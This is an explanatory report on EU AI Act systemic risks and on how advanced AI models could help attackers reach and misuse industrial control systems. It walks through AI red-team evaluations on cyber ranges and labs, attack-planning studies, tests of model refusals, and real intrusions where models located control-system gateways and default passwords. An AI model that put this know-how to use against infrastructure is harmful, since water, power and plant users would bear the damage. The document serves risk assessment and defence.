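# Disruption of critical sectors, harm to public health and mass illegal or false content from advanced AI models: how each could happen and how plausible it is

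## What counts as a systemic risk, and how to test whether it is plausible

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks, and firms can build it into many products. Governments worry that the most capable of these models could help someone attack a water plant or make a biological weapon, give bad medical advice to millions of people, or fill the internet with illegal and false material. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, calls these dangers systemic risks. It gives companies whose models carry such risks extra duties to assess and reduce them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission (the EU's executive) can fine companies that neglect those duties, according to its *General FAQ*.

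It is easy to read "systemic" as "very large". The legal meaning is narrower than that in some ways and wider in others.

### Article 3(65), clause by clause

Article 3(65) of the Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines systemic risk in one long sentence, and each clause adds a condition.

The Act defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so an unlikely catastrophe and a modest but very common injury can both qualify.

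The risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. As models improve, an ability that was high-impact two years ago may no longer count as such, even though it is no less dangerous if misused.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the model's reach (how many people, firms and products use it) or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Those effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a regulator does not have to wait for harm to occur.

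Last, the harm must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on it, to the people who use those products. A bank's help desk, a hospital booking service and a homework app may all run on one model, so a flaw in that model may appear in all three.

Read literally, this sentence requires a risk to be specific to frontier capabilities even where its impact comes from reach alone. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its binding articles, are looser. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the market. A mediocre model with 300 million users could therefore qualify under the recital, but probably not under the literal reading of the article. The binding article presumably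 takes precedence where the two conflict, but the choice matters a good deal for a harm like bad medical advice, where the number of people asking may matter more than how capable the model is.

### The presumption at 10^25 operations

Nobody can directly measure whether a model "matches the most advanced models", so the EU's legislators chose a stand-in. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The Commission estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions. The count includes the main training run, the making of artificial training data and any fine-tuning before release. The threshold was still 10^25 after the amendments of July 2026, but the Commission must change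 it when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act provides a way to correct each error. A provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may then argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can operate. Early notice matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 112* acknowledges that the measures the law requires may be harder to take after such a model is released.

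In practice the rule affects few companies. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten firms with the most advanced models (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). She also said that the risks now centre on cybersecurity and that biological weapons could become a problem in the future.

Training computation measures effort, which is only loosely linked to danger. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) points out that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk. A model may score below the frontier on general tests and still be good at helping with a cyberattack. He proposes adding tests for particular harmful behaviours to the tests of general ability. That seems right to me as a criticism of the threshold,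 though it is still an open question whether anyone can build good enough tests.

### The harms in recital 110, and what counts as critical infrastructure

The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists the feared harms: major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also lists what makes such harms more likely: greater capability and reach, misuse, unreliability, autonomy, access to tools, and safeguards that are easy to remove. It ends with the possibility of a chain reaction that affects "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

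The Act doesn't define "critical sectors", but it does define "critical infrastructure", using the definition in a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. The directive defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for an essential service. An essential service is one that is crucial for vital societal functions, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. The annex lists eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial markets, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. It includes cloud computing firms and large food wholesalers.

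The directive also requires governments to judge how serious a disruption is by considering how many people rely on the service, which other sectors depend on it, how severe the effects could be and how long they could last, how large an area they could affect, the operator's market share, and whether there are alternatives. A small town losing its only water supply for a week would be serious by most of these criteria, and much worse than a national bank's app failing for an hour, even though the app has far more users.

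### How the Code of Practice sorts the risks

The Code of Practice is meant to give companies something more practical than a definition. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. In an appendix, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out five types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Article 3(65) protects the same five interests.

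From the five types the drafters derived four specified systemic risks, which every signatory must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model helps to cause attacks or accidents with such materials.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
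- Harmful manipulation: the model enables the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at powerful decision-makers.

When signatories look for risks beyond these, they must draw on a wider list of examples. The list includes major accidents, concentration of power, and risks to critical sectors, public mental health, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes. It also includes illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, and specifically mentions child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without the subject's consent.

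A signatory cannot drop a specified risk. With the wider list, it considers which risks could come from its model, analyses them, and decides which, if any, are systemic. For the specified risks, it must also set measurable capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards. For the others, it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

| Harm | Place in the Code's appendix |
|---|---|
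| Cyberattack on power, water or hospitals | Specified, under cyber offence |
| Outage that a faulty AI tool causes, with no attacker | Wider list: major accidents, critical sectors |
| Biological weapon | Specified |
| Wrong medical advice | No entry of its own; falls under risks to public health |
| Harm to mental health | Wider list |
| Child sexual abuse material, intimate images without consent | Wider list |
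| False content | Wider list; specified only if it amounts to harmful manipulation |

To decide whether a risk is systemic, a signatory checks three essential characteristics, which repeat the conditions of Article 3(65), and six contributing ones: the risk grows with the model's capability, grows with its reach, moves fast, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, and lets a few people cause disproportionate damage. An engineered epidemic would have nearly all of the contributing characteristics. Harm to mental health from chatbots clearly grows with reach, but it is slow and isn't set off by a small group of attackers. That may be part of why the short list includes engineered epidemics but not harm to mental health.

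### Large harms that are not systemic

Suppose a few hundred people use a small image model, years behind the frontier, to make sexual images of children on their home computers. The harm is grave, but it fails the first test in the Code because it does not depend on the capabilities of the most advanced models. The EU instead addressed this harm through amendments in July 2026, which prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that this ban belongs with the Act's other outright prohibitions. Applying it does not require proof of a systemic risk.

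Or suppose a hospital buys a specialised program that misreads scans, and patients die. The harm is very serious, but it is confined to one product and does not spread from a general-purpose model to many products. The Act covers AI in medical devices separately, in its rules on high-risk systems.

Conversely, a risk can be systemic in law before it has hurt anyone, because foreseeable effects are enough. So we can infer very little from the label about how much damage a harm has done or how likely it is, and judging either takes a different kind of analysis.

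### Harm as a chain of steps

One way to judge a feared harm is to write it down as a series of steps, each of which has to happen before the next one can:

1. A capable model is available, as a product, a download or a stolen copy.
2. Someone attempts harm with it, or the model makes an error.
3. The attempt or error gets past the barriers in its way.
4. Damage follows.
5. The damage spreads to more people, firms or sectors.

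The barriers vary widely and include a model's refusal to answer, a password, a mechanical relief valve, the difficulty of growing a virus, and a pharmacist who notices a strange dose. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories for something similar called systemic risk modelling, a structured account of the pathways by which a risk could become real.

Writing the steps out makes it harder to mistake evidence about one step for evidence about all of them. If researchers show that a model can write working attack code, that is evidence about the first step and part of the third, but not about how many people want to attack a water plant or whether the plant has a hand-operated valve.

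### Uplift, with invented numbers

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than they would without it, when they could still use search engines, textbooks, older models and help from colleagues. It can let more people succeed in an attack, or let people who would have succeeded anyway do more damage. The Code's descriptions of the weapons and cyber risks cover both effects.

Here is a worked example for attacks on industrial plants. Every number in it is invented. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year. One attempt in five gains access to the plant's computers (0.2). Of those, one in ten comes from people who understand the physical process well enough to misuse it (0.1). Of those, one in ten causes physical damage (0.1). Then:

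100 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2 damaging events a year, or about one every five years.

Now suppose that an AI model is a good tutor in industrial engineering and raises the share who understand the process from 0.1 to 0.5. The total rises fivefold, to 1.0 a year. The share cannot exceed 1, so improving this step alone can multiply the total by at most ten. After that, the outcome depends on access and the plant's own safety equipment.

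| Invented case | Attempts | Access | Understanding | Damage | Events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| AI raises understanding | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Everyone understands the process | 100 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| AI raises understanding and triples attempts | 300 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| AI raises understanding, defenders halve access | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

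The number of attempts has no such ceiling, and it may rise threefold or thirtyfold if AI makes an attack easy enough to be worth trying. The new attackers may be less skilled than existing ones, in which case the later fractions fall and the total rises by less than the table shows. AI may also improve several steps at once, and those gains multiply. The last row accounts for defenders having the same tools.

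Multiplying the fractions is valid only if each one is calculated from the attempts that got through the previous step. Someone skilled enough to break into a plant's network is probably better than average at understanding the plant, and ignoring this will make the estimate too low.

When harm comes from a model's errors, there is no attacker, and the number of questions people ask matters in the way the number of attempts did above. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people ask a model a million health questions a day. It gives a dangerous answer to 1% of them, 5% of the people who get those answers act on them, and 1% of those who act are harmed. Each rate looks tolerable in a test report, but at this volume they add up to five people harmed a day.

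A count of events also leaves out their size. An event that costs €1 million and happens every five years averages €200,000 a year, while one that costs €1 billion and happens every fifty years averages €20 million a year. The last step of the chain, where damage spreads, can therefore matter more than all the fractions before it, and it usually has the least evidence.

### What each kind of evidence can show

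Tests show what a model can do under known conditions. A tester may question the model, try to bypass its safeguards, or have it attack a cyber range, a simulated network where attacks do no harm. It is harder to know whether a result holds outside the test, which the Code calls external validity. A model looks more dangerous than it is if the range has no alert defenders, and safer than it is if the tester fails to bring out its full abilities. Vanschoren adds that fixed tests may miss unforeseen harms and that skilled adversaries may find ways around the tests.

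Trials measure uplift more directly. Researchers give one group of people a model and another group only the usual tools, then compare how well they do at a task. This is the best evidence available on a single step. But the volunteers are not attackers, the task is usually a harmless substitute for the real one, and the trial covers only models available at the time. Finding no uplift from last year's model is therefore weak evidence that this year's model provides none.

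Incident records can establish that a step has happened in the world, which no test can do. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, because victims keep quiet, investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, and failed attempts are rarely recorded. An absence of recorded events is also hard to interpret. If damaging events occurred independently at a hypothetical rate of 0.2 a year, there would still be a 45% chance of seeing none in four years. At a rate of 1.0 a year, the chance would be about 2%. Four years without a recorded event are therefore good evidence against a rate of one a year, but almost no evidence on whether the true rate is one in five years or one in fifty.

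Forecasts are used for the steps that nobody can observe or safely test, such as how many people would try to start an epidemic if it were easier. The Code allows signatories to use forecasts and expert panels, and to express the final estimate as a number or as a word like "moderate". Forecasts help make disagreements precise, because two experts who differ on the total can find out which step they estimate differently. But for rare catastrophes, there are few past cases to check forecasters' records against, so a confident percentage may rest on little more than judgement.

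## How AI could help an attacker disrupt water, power and industry

A water company usually runs two kinds of computer network. The office network carries email, billing and staff records. The other, called operational technology, runs the physical equipment. It includes small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers, which open valves and start pumps while operators monitor and command them from a control room. A criminal who locks up the billing system costs the company money, but the taps still work. To cut off the water or make it unsafe, an attacker usually has to reach the controllers and misuse them.

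Few attackers manage it. Waterfall Security Solutions, a security vendor, counted just 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. A damaging attack generally has to get through six steps:

1. Find a plant worth attacking and some way to reach it.
2. Get into its computers, often through the office network, and move towards the controllers.
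3. Learn how the physical process works.
4. Change the process.
5. Defeat the safety systems that would keep the change from doing damage.
6. Do enough damage that staff cannot quickly put it right by hand.

Researchers have tested AI models on the second step far more than on the others, and there is very little public evidence on the last two.

### Finding a target

To choose a target, an attacker has to find out what equipment a utility runs, which of its systems can be reached from the internet and what known weaknesses those systems have. This is mostly reading, and a language model can do it at little cost for hundreds of utilities, including small ones that would not have been worth a skilled attacker's time.

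Once inside a network, the attacker still has to find the few machines that lead to the controllers. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of the security company Frenos, says in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) that AI "doesn't have the problem with patience" during this search. Smart Water Magazine's *Cybersecurity firm Dragos finds AI models helped attackers* reports that AI has already done this in one real intrusion, at a Mexican water utility, where Anthropic's Claude identified the gateway to the control systems without any background on them.

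The best defence at this step is to make controllers unreachable from the internet, so that attackers can't find them by searching it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which starts with disconnecting any system that doesn't need to be online.

### Getting in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, has published the most detailed evidence on break-ins. It builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and gives a model a starting point, a goal and a limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines on four sub-networks. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

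Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

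With only ten attempts, some of the rise from three successes to six may be luck. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate, given three successes in ten, is about 7% to 65%. A small improvement at each step can also double the score. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of each other, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish three attempts in ten, and 98.4% to finish six.

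"The Last Ones" was also an easy target, as AISI acknowledged. It had no defenders or defensive software, models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and they started with access to the network.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Zero Energy has much stronger protection, including automated software that watches individual machines for signs of attack, and its designers did not plant a way in. The designers predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra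 succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that reached the end. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

| Range | Model | Reported | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (office network, weak protection) | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
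| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (office network, strong protection) | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out most of the caveats to the Zero Energy result. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, one standard Windows protection was off, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. Zero Energy also has no pumps or valves. A mistake in the set-up put the models further inside the network than AISI intended, so the runs are weak evidence of how the models would do from outside.

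Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. The second remark is probably more relevant to utilities, because many of them are short of security staff and money.

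Results are more mixed in tests on real products. Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The difficulty labels are evidently rough, since the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. It solved none of the challenges in the top category, "Elite".

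An attacker who uses a commercial model also has to get past its refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the company's own figures. About one request in twelve still got through, but OpenAI also monitors accounts, so a determined attacker may lose access before finding a request that works.

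The layout of the network matters whichever model the attacker has. The training organisation SANS, discussing a 2026 report by the industrial security company Dragos, says the same intrusions were slower, easier to detect and easier to manage at companies that keep their networks well separated than at companies where everything is connected.

### How fast the break-in skills are improving

AISI has too few ranges to identify a trend, so it uses a larger set of short, separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one system. For each task, it measures or estimates how long a human expert would need. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

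In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

The acceleration does not seem to depend on any single model, since leaving any one out keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software engineering, imply 4.2 months. But only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure the limit of its abilities. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable, which makes all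 of them look weaker than they are.

These doubling times are for computer skills like reverse engineering and attacking websites. Damaging a power station needs other kinds of knowledge, so the figures don't measure how fast that ability is growing.

### Learning how the plant works

An intruder who could open or close any valve in a chemical plant might see several hundred of them on the screen, each labelled with a code. Closing most of them would do nothing or trigger a routine shutdown. To cause lasting damage, the intruder would have to know which few valves matter, in what state of the process, and what opening or closing them would do.

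This knowledge seems to be what most attackers lack. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a review by the security company Kaspersky of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary phishing, backdoors and ransomware. Among the handful that reached machinery, what separated one attack from another was whether the attacker understood the equipment well enough to break it. Serious groups put in months of work on this. Dragos observed one group scanning "entire control loops" on American industrial devices between March and July 2025, according to SecurityBrief US. (A control loop is a sensor, a controller and the equipment it adjusts.)

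A model trained on engineering textbooks and equipment manuals could shorten that work a great deal. The closest thing to a direct test is a study published in October 2026 by Frenos, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in alarming results. Frenos tested ten unnamed models: six frontier models, two American open-weight models and two foreign ones. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that Frenos ran 16,980 tests: 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulator runs.

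For each plan, the researchers told the model about the target, the attacker's existing access, the available actions and the objective. The model had to put the actions into a working sequence. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* reports that the researchers then used a simulation to check whether the plan would reach its objective.

| Models in the Frenos study | Complete plans that worked |
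|---|---|
| Three strongest frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9%, 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8%, 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The models planned attacks but did not carry them out, and Frenos did much of the attacker's work by describing the target. A real attacker would have to discover that information, and some of it, such as how a particular plant is wired, may exist only in the plant's own drawings or its engineers' memories. The models also sometimes left out necessary steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos said the study did not show that AI can choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

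The gap between the top three models and the other frontier models is odd. The low scorers may have been unable to plan an attack or may have refused to, and outsiders can't check which while the models remain anonymous. Even so, given a good description of a plant, the best models can usually work out a sequence of actions that would achieve an attacker's aim. That is a large part of the engineering skill that Kaspersky found to be scarce.

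### Changing the process

AISI's Cooling Tower is a cyber range built around operational technology. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but the model got stuck in the part that imitates an ordinary office network, so the attempt did not test its industrial skills. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. Like "The Last Ones", Cooling Tower was small and undefended.

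Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy that sells defences against AI attackers, used real equipment in an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitates a factory. The laboratory has hundreds of devices, real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in separate zones as in a working plant. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the company gave two unnamed frontier models the boundaries of the network and general directions, but no technical documents. The models needed human approval to exploit any weakness or take any action with a physical effect.

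The models achieved all eight objectives. In one run they went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In the last test, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it. In another test, a model found one machine with open connections to 14 industrial devices. It could have used that machine to change both what the equipment did and what the operators saw.

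Most of this took no special ingenuity, because the models mainly used functions the devices already had and passwords nobody had changed, as a skilled engineer might. Their advantage was speed, since a single run did work that used to take several specialists days. But moving an arm on command is far less serious than wrecking a production line. Because people approved each dangerous action, the test also doesn't show how often the models would have broken something by accident, or revealed the intrusion, if left alone.

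AI has helped less with devices that are harder to control. Researchers at Forescout, another security vendor, used AI to adapt existing attack code to industrial controllers, but this took a lot of expert guidance and more than $500 of model use. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* describes this as impractical for criminals. The need for expert guidance is surely the larger obstacle, since a ransomware gang could easily afford $500. Forescout still warns operators not to dismiss flaws in industrial devices merely because they look hard to exploit.

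### Safety systems and running the plant by hand

If an attacker raises the pressure in a pipe too high, a spring-loaded relief valve opens because of the pressure itself, and no computer command can prevent this. Many plants also have separate safety controllers that shut equipment down when a reading leaves its safe range, and local switches that block remote commands.

Barriers of this kind appeared in the Booz Allen tests, where one controller at first rejected a stop command and a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. Help Net Security reports that in other cases the models changed method or found another route. As a rough rule, this suggests that AI may help an attacker get round any safeguard that is a computer on a reachable network, but does little against purely mechanical ones. How much protection this gives depends on the plant, because not every dangerous condition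 has a mechanical device to prevent it.

If damage begins, staff can isolate the affected equipment, switch to manual control and start repairs. A utility that has practised this may be able to keep supplying water even when its computers don't work. Armed forces rehearse this in Locked Shields, an exercise in Tallinn. According to SANS, its main lesson is how to operate infrastructure "through a successful attack" instead of only trying to prevent one.

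AI could weaken manual recovery indirectly by letting one group attack many plants at once. There may be enough engineers and spare parts to repair one damaged pumping station but not twenty. This is an inference from how repairs work and has not been tested.

### Whether the results carry over to a real plant

Critics of the range results usually object that nobody was defending the range. In March 2026 the NCSC considered attacks by current models noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of AI export controls. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reported that AI systems tested on realistic networks overlooked hidden ways in, varied a lot from run to run and left warning signs when defences were active.

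That objection is now somewhat weaker. The Astra models got past Zero Energy's automated protection in every completed run. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Sabin in October that AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily triggering alerts. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it in time, which would be hard for a small water company if the attacker needs 16 minutes. Automated defences may help. Booz Allen claims its countermeasures cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95%, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*, but the company tested a product it sells.

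Differences between plants are a better reason for doubt. Laboratory equipment tends to be recent and to match its manuals, while a real waterworks may contain forty years of repairs, replacements and undocumented changes. What an attacker learns at one waterworks may not apply at another. Failed attempts are also riskier outside the laboratory. In the Booz Allen laboratory, a model altered the wrong version of an operator's display, detected that nothing had changed, and tried again, but in a working plant the first attempt might have alerted the staff.

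Even an unsuccessful attack can interrupt a service, as Sabin points out, because industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands. An AI tool that lets many unskilled attackers reach industrial networks could therefore cause outages even if none of them understood the industrial process. These outages would probably be shorter than those from a well-designed attack, because the equipment would usually survive.

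Those who take the test results more seriously reply that the scores understate what the models can do. Thomas told Sabin that Frenos had used a relatively simple harness, the software that feeds a model information and carries out its commands, and that a better one could have improved the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling". On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens.

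This reply is convincing for every step done on a computer. Cooling Tower went from unsolved to solved in about a month, and the only change was a newer version of the same model. But a better harness won't give an attacker drawings that exist only on paper or hold a relief valve shut. So the tests are good evidence that AI will help more attackers reach the controls of weakly protected plants, but much weaker evidence that those attackers will then cause lasting physical damage.

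### How soon open-weight models catch up

A company can monitor and ban users of a closed model, but not users of an open-weight model once it is released. Attackers will therefore get today's best abilities without restrictions roughly when open-weight models match today's closed ones, and defenders have until then to prepare.

That gap is shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, with older closed models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On the ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Open-weight models can also be far cheaper to run. A 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with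 GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which did not get as far.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 later that month. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16, which again implies a lag of about five months. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

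Open-weight models' lag behind closed models looks longer on harder work. In 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so in 20 on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was steadier over long attacks than GLM-5.2 but had no verified successes on the real software and hardware in its hardest set. In the Frenos study, the best open-weight model produced working plans less than half as often as the top three closed models, though one snapshot can't show how many months behind it is.

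According to Help Net Security, the NCSC estimates that open-weight models currently lag by four to six months and expects them to reach cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. The forecast assumes that open-weight developers can reproduce the large jumps of 2026, and AISI cautions that its own measurements do not predict whether they will. Even if they take twice as long, a utility would have only about a year to test and upgrade its control systems. That work can interrupt service, so operators tend to postpone it until an interruption is acceptable.

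## What attacks on infrastructure have done so far, and AI's part in them

In 2026 attackers spoiled the food in hundreds of French supermarkets, wrecked the compressors of an Israeli food plant and changed the water pressure in some American towns. The public accounts of these attacks contain no evidence that AI was used. Investigators have found that intruders used AI in other attacks on infrastructure, but so far no attack with good evidence of AI use has had a physical effect.

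News coverage often doesn't separate what an attack did from AI's part in it, so it helps to ask of every case what the attackers reached, what happened physically, what evidence there is that they used AI, and who is making these claims.

### Attacks with good evidence of AI

The best-documented case began in December 2025, when an unknown attacker started breaking into Mexican government bodies. In January 2026 the attacker entered the office network of the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files from the intrusions, most of them AI-written attack scripts. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and build the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data.

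Claude surveyed the utility's network and found the gateway to the control systems. The gateway's login page required only a password, according to HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも*, which covers a briefing by Dragos chief executive Robert Lee. Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation and listed default and known passwords to try. The attempt to get into the controls failed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*.

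Dragos sells industrial security and gains from alarming findings, but OpenAI has confirmed part of the account. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise stolen material, and that it had banned the accounts. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government bodies among the victims, while Help Net Security counts nine.

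The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, according to Dragos, and the AI found the control systems without any prompt about them. In terms of the first section's worked example, AI added an attempt that might never have happened, but it did not help the attacker get any further. A password that wasn't on the list seems to have stopped the attacker.

On 19 August 2026 five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of an "active threat" to the Siemens S7 series, a common family of industrial controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes attackers who use internet scanning services to look for exposed controllers, then connect to them with AI-generated scripts that pass for ordinary monitoring software. The most frequent targets are in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

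These scripts can read and change a controller's memory and program. The attackers have done both, which the agencies interpret as reconnaissance, tests of the tools, or preparation for later disruption. The advisory's main text doesn't identify a victim or attacker, report any physical damage, or explain how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts. The most worrying detail is that the targeted controller models include safety controllers. An attacker who reprogrammed those would remove one of the safeguards that keep a wrong command from causing an accident.

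How much AI added here is debatable. The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required". But the scripts rely on snap7, a free software library that already handles communication with Siemens controllers, and Help Net Security points out that sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years. AI probably saved a competent programmer some days of work.

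Less capable groups may gain more from AI than capable ones. Help Net Security describes ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. Its developers left its support for the Siemens protocol incomplete and never wrote the function that opens a valve. A logic error also made the program delete itself before it could do anything. A current coding model could probably have fixed these faults, although the developers would still have needed to know which valve to open.

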